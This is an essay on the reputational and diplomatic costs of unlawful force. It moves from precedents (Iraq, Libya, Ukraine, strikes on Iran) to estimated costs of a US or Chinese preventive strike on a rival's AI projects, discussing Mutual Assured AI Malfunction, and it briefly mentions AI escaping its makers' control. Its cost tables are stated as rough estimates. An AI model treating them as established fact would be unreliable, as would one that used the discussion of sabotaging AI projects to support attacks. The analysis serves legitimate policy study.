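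### Agreements signed after Iraq and Georgia

Treaties signed after contested wars provide a rough check on whether other states still trust the one that used force. Chile had a seat on the Security Council in 2003 and would not support the American draft resolution. That June it signed a trade agreement that it had negotiated with the United States before the war. Morocco and Bahrain signed similar agreements in 2004, when Arab opinion of the United States was very low.

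*Reputational Costs Beyond Treaty Exclusion*, a law review article, argues that breaches of security commitments lead to hostile alliances, arming by rivals and less informal cooperation, which a count of lost treaties leaves out. Finland's entry into NATO fits the argument well. American experience after Iraq fits it badly, since France and Germany were among the eleven states that met in June 2003 to set up the Proliferation Security Initiative, an American plan to intercept shipments of weapons of mass destruction. The initiative was informal, and its members had to rely on one another's intelligence, although American intelligence had just helped to justify the invasion.

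More surprisingly, Georgia agreed in November 2011 to let Russia join the World Trade Organization, three years after Russian troops had marched into Georgia. As a member, Georgia could have held up Russia's entry. It agreed on condition that a neutral company would monitor trade through Abkhazia and South Ossetia, which took years to arrange. The nuclear treaty that Obama and Medvedev signed in 2010 also provided for monitoring, allowing each side up to 18 inspections a year at the other's bases.

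Climate agreements are a poor test of trust. Other governments kept negotiating with Russia at the annual climate conferences after 2022, but they would have gained nothing by leaving out a large polluter. Brewster makes this point about public goods in general, arguing that excluding a violator from an environmental treaty may do more harm than the violation.

### Iraq, Libya and North Korea

Promises not to attack have fared worse. Cebul and colleagues recall that in the 1990s Tariq Aziz, then a senior Iraqi minister, complained to United Nations weapons inspectors that Iraq had no guarantee against attack whether it complied or not. They also cite the political scientist Robert Jervis, who thought the Bush administration had weakened its threats in 2002 and 2003 by refusing to promise that Saddam Hussein could stay in power if he disarmed.

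Before Muammar Gaddafi dismantled Libya's nuclear programme in 2003, he repeatedly sought and obtained assurances that the United States would not try to overthrow him. In 2011 NATO's air campaign helped rebels overthrow him. That March, North Korea's foreign ministry described the Libyan deal as a way of disarming a country before attacking it. After North Korea's nuclear test in January 2016, its state media said that Saddam Hussein and Gaddafi had been destroyed after giving up their nuclear programmes. When Donald Trump's national security adviser, John Bolton, proposed Libya as a model for North Korea in 2018, North Korea threatened to cancel its leader's summit with Trump. The summit took place and Trump offered security guarantees, but North Korea kept its weapons.

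The Security Council had authorized the Libyan campaign, so North Korea's complaint does not depend on illegality. It would apply to any war that removed a government after it had given in to American demands. North Korea also had reason to exaggerate the lesson, since its nuclear programme was much older than either war.

In *The Art of Coercion* (2025), Pauly reports that strong states succeed in coercing others only about a third of the time. He argues that their targets often refuse because they expect punishment even if they comply. His cases are South Africa, Iraq, Libya and Iran. Monteiro had earlier used the same reasoning in *Why US Power Does Not Deter Challenges* to explain why American threats failed against North Korea and Iran.

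### Two attacks on Iran during negotiations

American and Iranian negotiators held five rounds of nuclear talks in the spring of 2025 and planned a sixth for 15 June in Oman. Israel attacked Iran on 13 June, and the United States joined nine days later. Iran cancelled the sixth round and soon passed a law suspending cooperation with international nuclear inspectors. The two governments were negotiating again when a much larger attack began on 28 February 2026, as Just Security noted that day.

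Attacks like these damage an assurance that diplomats seldom need to state, that a government is safe while it is negotiating. They also weaken the position of officials who argued for talks. But Iran already had a reason to distrust Washington, because Trump abandoned the 2015 nuclear agreement in 2018 while inspectors were still reporting that Iran was keeping it. A year before American bombs fell on Iran, *Damned If They Do, Damned If They Don't* (Pauly 2024) used the Iranian negotiations to show how much depends on the credibility of assurances. It is therefore hard to say how much of Iran's distrust comes from the strikes.

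Iran nevertheless accepted the deal of June 2026, when it needed the fighting to stop. A government that distrusted American promises would ask for immediate benefits, such as the sanctions relief and shipping charges that Iran obtained, but Iran's hold over the Strait of Hormuz could explain those terms equally well. The deal did not settle the nuclear dispute, where trust matters most. Iran could close the strait again if Washington broke its word, but it could not quickly replace any enriched uranium it handed over.

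There is little sign that the strikes damaged the credibility of American trade promises. Japan and the European Union reached trade deals with Washington in July 2025, within weeks of the first bombing, but they were trying to escape tariffs, so the deals do not prove that they trusted those promises. Their doubts about American trade commitments came mainly from the tariffs, as Downs and Jones would predict.

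### The Budapest Memorandum and the grain deal

When the Soviet Union collapsed, about 1,900 of its long-range nuclear warheads were in Ukraine, though Moscow controlled their launch codes. Ukraine agreed to send them to Russia. In return, Russia, the United States and Britain signed the Budapest Memorandum in December 1994, promising to respect Ukraine's borders and not to use force against it. The memorandum's only means of enforcement were consultation and, in the event of nuclear aggression, an appeal to the Security Council, where Russia has a veto. All the warheads had left Ukraine by 1996. Russia broke its promise in 2014 and again, on a far larger scale, in 2022.

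In December 2024 Ukraine's foreign ministry cited the "bitter experience" of the Budapest Memorandum and rejected any substitute for NATO membership. The ministry was judging Russia on its promise not to attack, and both schools of thought about reputation would expect Russia's credibility on that promise to suffer most.

Russia and Ukraine continued to make and keep agreements on less vital matters during the war. In July 2022, five months after the invasion, they agreed to let ships carry grain out of three Ukrainian ports on the Black Sea. Ukraine would not sign a document with Russia, so each signed a separate one with Turkey and the United Nations. Russian missiles hit the port of Odesa the next day, but the ships still sailed, and in a year they carried almost 33 million tonnes of food.

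The Black Sea grain deal required very little trust. Teams of Russians, Ukrainians, Turks and UN staff inspected the ships near Istanbul, so Russia could check that they brought no weapons. Russia also had its own reasons to take part, since the United Nations promised to help with its food and fertilizer exports, and countries it wanted to please were short of grain. Russia left the deal in July 2023, complaining that its exporters had gained too little. Ukraine then opened its own route close to the western coast of the Black Sea, where its missiles and sea drones had driven away the Russian fleet. That route was soon carrying similar quantities without any promise from Russia.

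Prisoner exchanges need even less trust. Each side hands over prisoners as it receives its own people, and still holds others whom the other side wants back. Russia and Ukraine exchanged 1,000 people each over three days in May 2025. Russian gas also flowed through Ukrainian pipelines to Europe until the end of 2024, under a 2019 contract. Gazprom kept paying for transit, though Ukraine said it was paying too little.

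### Where inspection cannot replace trust

These cases support a common reply to worries about credibility, which is that governments deal with states they distrust whenever both sides gain and each can check what the other does. Tariffs, grain shipments and missile numbers can all be inspected, and a partner that finds cheating can stop keeping its own side of the bargain. The remaining harm from distrust is the need for extra safeguards, such as inspectors, mediators and shorter agreements, and no study has measured how much of that need results from unlawful force.

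The reply fails when a state promises not to attack another in exchange for its disarmament. Inspectors can confirm that warheads or uranium have left a country, but they cannot confirm that another government will not attack next year. By the time anyone detects a breach, the victim has already given up what might have deterred it. Self-interest is also a weak safeguard, because disarmament makes an attack less dangerous for the attacker. Ukraine and Libya both gave up their programmes and were later attacked.

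Negotiators can reduce the risk by dividing the bargain into steps, so that neither side gives up much before the other has done its part. Allied troops or weapons can also protect a state that disarms, and Ukraine has sought both. A government that has attacked during talks can probably still obtain such concessions, but it will have to do its part earlier and leave the other side better able to retaliate.

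## Reasoning from precedent: the likely price of a preventive strike on a rival's AI facilities

No great power has openly attacked another's AI facilities, so any estimate of the consequences abroad for the attacker must be inferred from other cases. The closest are attacks meant to keep a state from acquiring a feared weapon, such as Israel's raid on Osirak, and the victim was weaker than the attacker in all of them. These cases can still give rough ranges if the assumptions are stated. Since 2025, strategists have argued mainly about whether threats against AI projects would work and have said much less about how third countries would react.

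### Deterrence by sabotage

The debate began with *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. By superintelligence they mean AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. They expect that a state with sole control of it could overwhelm every rival, and that any rival great power would sabotage the project before that happened.

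*Superintelligence Strategy* describes a situation in which rivals would sabotage any state's bid for AI dominance. It calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with nuclear mutual assured destruction. The rivals' possible responses escalate from covert sabotage through open cyberattacks to physical attacks on data centres and, finally, wider hostilities. The expectation of sabotage should deter a government from bidding for dominance. The MAIM chapter's only line about diplomatic consequences is that some cyber sabotage would bring "minimal diplomatic fallout".

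### What the critics say about reactions abroad

Critics have mostly attacked the mechanics of the threat. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organization that wants governments to halt work on superintelligence, published one such critique, *Refining MAIM*, by a single researcher. The critique argues that rivals cannot reliably see when a project crosses a red line, and that sabotage would probably delay a project without stopping it. It mentions diplomacy only briefly, warning that overt attacks "risk substantial diplomatic and escalatory consequences", and does not specify which governments would react or how.

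Wildeford and Delaney, two researchers at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, write in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that the world now regards training an AI model as normal and legitimate, but firing missiles at data centres as "beyond the pale". In a later essay, *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney thinks that states already treat cyberattacks as routine but that physical strikes on civilian AI projects lie far outside current norms.

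Delaney estimates a chance of about 70 per cent that China would expect a lone American superintelligence to disempower it. If it did, he thinks there is about a 60 per cent chance that China would attack hard enough to delay American AI by six months or more, and then about a 60 per cent chance that Washington would back down. The chance of all three is roughly 25 per cent. His reasons for doubting that China would attack include fear of American retaliation, but not lost trade, hostile votes or sanctions by third countries.

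*Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) is an early critique from the RAND Corporation, which does much of its research for the American government. Mazarr restated the case the next year in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. He argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons, or trust its intelligence enough to start a war based on it. He proposes that the two countries formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and that both make their systems harder to cripple. Another RAND paper, *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026), also relies on resilience to discourage conflict. Mazarr's essay hardly covers third states.

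The defenders of MAIM make the fullest argument about diplomacy. The RAND critics called threats of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, answer that those words better describe the bid for dominance. They expect norms to change as officials grasp the danger, and note that nuclear deterrence would have sounded absurd in 1930. Even allies of the country building superintelligence would have reason to worry, because a system that escaped its makers' control would threaten them too. At that point, they write, "it will not be difficult" for a government to justify sabotage at home and abroad.

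They compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme by force, but the comparison only partly supports their forecast. The treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons has been in force since 1970, international inspectors help to enforce it, and Iran had few friends in the West. Allied governments reacted mildly to the strikes of June 2025, but in 2026 Spain still closed its bases and Britain at first refused the use of its own. No treaty limits the development of AI, and no inspectorate could confirm an attacker's claims. For the diplomatic damage to be less than Washington suffered over Iran, opposition to dangerous AI projects would have to become stronger than opposition to nuclear proliferation is now.

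In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. They think a preventive war with a peer would probably be extremely damaging to the United States even if it stood a good chance of winning. They also doubt that the usual loss of reputation would hold back a state on the verge of dominance, because the gains could be far larger and a dominant state would need other countries less.

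If a state attacks to prevent dominance and succeeds, no state becomes dominant, and other governments can still penalize the attacker. It should therefore expect the usual penalties. These may not deter it, since a government that fears for its survival will accept a great deal of unpopularity.

### Iranian drones and Amazon's data centres

The closest precedent so far occurred during a larger war. On 1 March 2026, the day after the United States and Israel attacked Iran, Iranian drones struck two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates. Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers* describes fires, power cuts and further damage as firefighters put out the flames. Soon afterwards, a drone that hit something nearby apparently damaged a third Amazon centre, in Bahrain. People in the Emirates lost access to banking and food-delivery apps. Ten days after the first strikes,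 the Emirati centres were still not working normally.

*AWS in the Cross-Hairs* (Moffet and Travers, 2026) reports that American and Israeli forces bombed at least two data centres in Tehran on 5 March. It describes an attack in the Emirates as probably the first direct military attack on a big American cloud company.

The legal argument over these strikes has mostly concerned the rules on how states fight, which apply to both sides whoever started the war. Under those rules, a building is a lawful target only if it makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying it would bring a definite military advantage. Iranian state television said the strikes were meant "to identify the role of these centres" in supporting the enemy. As Just Security points out, an attacker must settle that question before firing and, if in doubt, presume the building is civilian. No public evidence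 shows that any army was using the centres.

Lawyers disagree more about buildings that serve both soldiers and civilians. The United States and Israel hold that the whole building becomes a target, and that the attacker need not count the loss of the civilian part when weighing the harm. The International Committee of the Red Cross holds that the attacker must count it. Moffet and Travers are stricter than Just Security. They think the Iranian strikes were probably war crimes, and doubt that a bomb can ever hit military servers without also hitting the civilian ones beside them. They found too little information to judge the strikes on Tehran.

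A preventive strike on a rival's AI project would be hard to justify under these rules. Just Security writes that a data centre does not become a lawful target just because it was once used to train a military system. The military use must be current or planned, and the advantage from destroying the data centre cannot be speculative. An attacker who feared what a company's next model might make possible would struggle to meet that test. Other states could then object to its choice of target as well as its use of force.

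Governments responded to the Gulf attacks as a whole, so nobody can say how much of the condemnation Iran drew for hitting data centres rather than airports and hotels. The Security Council resolution of 11 March had 135 sponsors (Middle East Eye, *UN Security Council condemns Iran attacks on Gulf*, 2026). It called the attacks a "serious threat to international peace and security" and also condemned Iranian moves to close the Strait of Hormuz (Arab News, *UN Security Council adopts resolution demanding end to Iran strikes*, 2026). China and Russia abstained because the text ignored the American and Israeli attacks, AFP (2026) reported.

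### Three scenarios

The estimates below cover three kinds of attack.

- Covert sabotage. Nobody dies, the damage stays inside the target, and investigators identify the attacker a year or more later.
- One overt strike. It destroys a single site far from any city and kills a handful of people, all of them citizens of the attacked country. No service fails abroad, and the fighting stops there.
- A sustained campaign. It lasts for months and kills hundreds or thousands, including foreigners. Banks and hospitals in third countries lose cloud services, and deliveries of chips to them fall.

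Several assumptions apply to all three. Most states reject the attacker's claim of self-defence, and no change of leader softens the reaction. The victim's own retaliation does not count as an imposed cost. American output is about $30 trillion a year and China's about $19 trillion.

The Security Council could not act in any of the scenarios, because the victim would veto a resolution authorizing the attack and the attacker would veto one condemning it. The natural comparison for the Iraq war was the same war with a mandate. Since no mandate is possible here, the nearest alternative is an attack that most governments accept as self-defence.

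### The United States as attacker

| Kind of cost | Covert sabotage | One overt strike | Sustained campaign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bases and transit | None | Up to two hosts refuse | Several hosts refuse or set conditions |
| Allied troops and money | None | None | Up to $25 billion |
| Public opinion in Western Europe | Too small for a poll to detect | Loss of up to a quarter of favourable opinion | Loss of a third to three-fifths |
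| General Assembly votes | No vote | No vote, or 90 to 130 states against it | 90 to 140 states against it |
| Memberships | None | None | None |
| Sanctions and boycotts | None | Up to $5 billion a year | $5 billion to $45 billion a year |
| Rearmament by third states | None | None | New defence ties that leave out Washington |
| Credibility | Some, if it had denied the act | Its promises not to attack | Also its name as a reliable supplier of technology |

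The covert column rests on two precedents. Israel's 2007 raid on the Syrian reactor, which it did not admit for years, brought it almost no penalty. Around 2010 the computer worm Stuxnet damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges. Journalists traced it to the United States and Israel, but neither government admitted it and no third state imposed sanctions. By the time investigators name a culprit, other governments have usually turned to new disputes. The column also assumes that the damage stays inside the target, which is the assumption most likely to fail. Wildeford and Delaney expect advanced AI to make it easier to imitate another state's methods, which would raise the risk of blaming the wrong country.

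The Iran war is the precedent for access to bases in a single strike. In that war, Spain refused the use of its airfields and Britain restricted the use of its own. The attacker might not need anyone's permission for one raid, so a refusal could have no effect. A campaign against China would depend much more on bases in Japan, South Korea and the Philippines, whose governments would know that China could hit them. The assumption is that these governments would be at least as careful as the Gulf governments were over Iran.

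The lack of a mandate probably cost Washington about $9 billion in allied money in 2003, or 0.08 per cent of American output. The same share today is about $25 billion. That is an upper limit on the allied money Washington would lose by striking without a mandate, because allies that trade heavily with China might give nothing even to a war they accepted as lawful.

Only 27 per cent of Germans and of French people still viewed the United States favourably in 2026, so that share cannot fall by 36 points again, as it did in Germany before the invasion of Iraq. The falls therefore have to be compared in proportion. Between the summer of 2002 and March 2003, the share with a favourable view fell by about a third in Britain, half in France and three-fifths in Germany. Between 2025 and 2026, it fell by a quarter in France and by less than a fifth in Britain and Germany. That period included the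 first strikes on Iran, the raid on Venezuela and the start of the second Iran war. Trump's tariffs and his designs on Greenland also caused part of the fall, so a quarter is a generous upper limit for a single strike.

The range for votes applies the shares of UN members that condemned the invasions of Panama (47 per cent) and Grenada (68 per cent) to today's 193 members. In the campaign column, the top of the range is 73 per cent, the share that condemned Russia in 2022. A single strike might also lead to no vote at all. No government dared to sponsor a resolution on Iraq in 2003, though China, if struck, could sponsor its own.

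No government imposed sanctions on the United States over Iraq, so the trade row is based on private boycotts. American exports to France may have fallen by about $1.7 billion a year after 2003, or 0.015 per cent of American output. The same share of output today would be about $5 billion. The upper figure for a campaign assumes ten times that loss, a multiple that has no precedent, to allow for boycotts in many countries at once and for customers who drop American cloud companies after their own services fail.

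### China as attacker

| Kind of cost | Covert sabotage | One overt strike | Sustained campaign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bases and transit | None | None | Little, since it has few bases abroad |
| Allied troops and money | None | None | None |
| Public opinion in rich countries | Too small for a poll to detect | Loss of up to a quarter of favourable opinion | Loss of a third to three-fifths |
| General Assembly votes | No vote | 100 to 140 states against it | 100 to 140 states against it |
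| Memberships | None | None | Perhaps a seat on the Human Rights Council |
| Sanctions by third states | On named people and firms | Output 1 to 2.5 per cent lower after four years | 1 to 2 per cent of output a year, or $190 billion to $380 billion |
| Rearmament by third states | None | Slow growth in Asian defence budgets | Budgets 14 to 29 per cent above trend after three years |
| Credibility | Some, if it had denied the act | Its promises not to attack | Also its promises to its neighbours |

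Most of these figures are based on Russia's experience, because China has fought no comparable war in recent decades. The vote figures are based on the resolutions on Crimea and the 2022 invasion. The sanctions figures for a single strike are based on estimates for Russia from 2014 to 2018, and those in the campaign column on estimates since 2022. The rearmament figure is the amount by which European defence budgets in 2025 exceeded their earlier trend, minus any part that American pressure might explain. Using it here assumes that Japan, South Korea, Australia and India would respond to a Chinese attack as Europe responded to a Russian one. The opinion figures are the same as the American ones because no better data are available.

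Two differences from the Russian case lower the sanctions estimate for China. China trades with many of the countries that would have to punish it, so sanctions would hurt their exporters far more than sanctions on Russia did. The Russian figures also include American sanctions, whereas here the United States would be the victim, and its trade war with China would count as part of the conflict.

A third difference works the other way, because the United States has allies bound to defend it and Ukraine had none in 2014 or 2022. The United States has more than thirty allies in NATO, whose promise of mutual defence covers North America, and defence treaties with Japan and South Korea. After an open attack on American soil, these governments would have to decide whether to join the war, and those that did not want to fight might offer sanctions as a safer way to honour their commitments. Trump's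 quarrels with the allies over tariffs, bases and Greenland would make some of them less eager to help. But Latvia, Poland or Japan could hardly abandon these commitments, since they rely on them for their own defence.

The top of the Chinese range for sanctions is more than eight times the top of the American range for boycotts, and because China's economy is smaller, the gap is even larger as a share of output. The estimates show this gap only because the precedents do. They would be wrong if Europe, Japan and India were more willing to sanction the United States over a war with China than they were over Iraq. A campaign that left their hospitals without computers might well make them more willing, as the loss of the airliner over Ukraine in 2014 did in the case of Russia.

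If the earlier pattern held, as it probably would, the effects of votes and suspended talks would fade within months, public opinion would recover over several years, and sanctions would ease only when the fighting stopped. Allied rearmament against China might not fade.

### A victim with nuclear weapons

None of the states attacked in these precedents had nuclear weapons, but the United States and China both do. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 American nuclear policy review allowed for a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack, so even an attack without missiles could risk nuclear retaliation.

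Even a small risk of nuclear war would outweigh the diplomatic price of a strike. In the worst American case, $45 billion a year in lost trade for six years and $25 billion in missing allied help come to about $295 billion. A modest assumption is that a nuclear exchange would destroy the equivalent of one year of American output, or $30 trillion. A one per cent chance of such an exchange would then cost $300 billion on average, about as much as the entire diplomatic price. An attacker that takes escalation seriously will therefore give little weight to the reaction of third states, and ignoring escalation would be a much larger error than misjudging that reaction.

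Nuclear weapons would also change how third states behave. A host government might close its airfields because it feared a missile attack, but cite the UN Charter as its reason. Others might care more about ending the crisis than about punishing whoever started it. The response to Russia suggests that fear of a nuclear power limits military help to the victim much more than it limits sanctions. Western governments would not fight in Ukraine, but they froze Russia's reserves within days of the 2022 invasion.

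### Dependence on either side's AI

Moffet and Travers put the number of data centres worldwide at more than 12,000, with 45 per cent in the United States. Amazon alone runs over 900 in more than 50 countries. A fire at one French centre in 2021 knocked out more than 3.6 million web pages. A Chinese campaign against American centres would therefore harm bystanders more than an American campaign against Chinese ones, and bystanders react more strongly when they are harmed. Delaney makes a related point about deaths, suggesting that governments that want sabotage to stay limited should build data centres in remote places.

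Dependence can also discourage governments from objecting. A country whose banks and ministries run on American AI systems has a reason to avoid a quarrel with Washington, much as banks in neutral countries refused Russian business to keep their access to the dollar. Countries that have built their services on Chinese models would have the same reason to avoid a quarrel with Beijing. After February 2026, the Gulf states had more reason to resent Washington but also needed its navy more.

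The chip supply makes the campaign scenario worse for both attackers. Taiwan makes most of the advanced chips that either side would need, and any war that interrupted their supply would raise the price of computing everywhere. Third countries would blame someone for the increase, but the closure of the Strait of Hormuz is a poor guide to whom. India, Japan and Europe bore the losses from the disruption to oil supplies, yet their governments mostly only urged restraint.

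### Agreement that the project was dangerous

Hendrycks and Khoja's forecast depends on other governments sharing the attacker's fear. If they did, the best precedent would be Kosovo, where NATO acted without a UN mandate but the United States lost very little allied help. The consequences abroad for the attacker would then fall towards the bottom of every range.

An attacker would have difficulty proving that the threat was real. Inspectors had found nothing improper at Osirak before Israel bombed it, and the American intelligence on Iraq's weapons in 2003 turned out to be false. Evidence about AI would be harder to judge than evidence about reactors. Mazarr says there is no obvious threshold at which a project becomes intolerable, and MIRI's critique adds that even the developers cannot predict what their next model will be able to do. Even an attacker who was right could not easily prove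 it afterwards, since the attack would have destroyed the evidence.

Hendrycks and Khoja's partial answer is that states should issue warnings and take milder steps first, so that a rival that ignores them and fortifies its project has confirmed its intentions. Third states would at least have seen the warnings. But a country might fortify its data centres because another state had threatened to bomb them, so fortification is weaker evidence of its intentions.

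The attacker's own conduct may persuade other states more than its evidence does. Delaney thinks that a China frightened enough to sabotage American AI would probably also accept limits on its own AI. A government that bombed a rival's laboratory while racing ahead with its own work would seem to want dominance for itself, and neutral states already complain about double standards. Stopping comparable work at home before the strike would mean giving up something valuable, which other states could check and would find hard to dismiss.

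### Attacking during a dialogue

In September 2026, after a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, Washington announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China, with another exchange due by November (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). The estimates above assume no such talks, which raise the likely penalties abroad for a strike in some ways and lower them in others.

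A strike while the talks continued would repeat what happened to Iran in June 2025 and February 2026. Every government negotiating with the attacker would see that talks offered no safety. Third states that had hoped the talks would protect them from a war between the two would readily blame the attacker. If the talks had produced the mutual promise not to attack that Mazarr recommends, the strike would violate that promise as well as the UN Charter, just as Russia's invasion of Ukraine violated both the Budapest Memorandum and the Charter.

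Talks could also reduce the penalties an attacker would face abroad. If the two governments agreed on a limit and on inspections, and one of them then expelled the inspectors, the other could cite a rule its rival had accepted. That would give it a better case for a strike than any attacker could make today. The American "material breach" argument of 2003 was similar, and it failed to persuade most states while inspections were still producing results. Such an argument would therefore be most likely to persuade them after inspections had plainly failed.

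### Surveys and war games

War games have so far not tested how other countries would respond to a strike. The researcher who wrote MIRI's critique had watched or played two tabletop exercises, *Superintelligence Rising* and *AI 2027*, in which players represent governments and AI companies. The American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other covertly, and both kept developing AI, but more slowly. The researcher had not yet seen a game in which spying, cyberattacks or even physical strikes halted development, but acknowledged that the sample was small. The critique describes the effect on the AI projects but not how players representing other countries responded.

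If an attack only delays the rival, the attacker may have to repeat it, and each repetition moves the likely price from that of a single strike towards that of a campaign. In the two columns for the United States, the upper ends of the ranges differ by a factor of nine for trade alone.

Delaney's 25 per cent is one researcher's judgement, and it concerns the two rivals rather than third countries. An experiment on third-country opinion would be fairly easy to run, because Tago and his colleagues have built most of it in Japan. Researchers could replace the dictator in that scenario with a data centre, vary the number of deaths, the quality of the evidence and whether the local banking system failed, and ask the same questions in Germany, India and Indonesia. The experiment would measure only opinion, which is the easiest of the eight losses to measure and has seldom determined what a government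 did.
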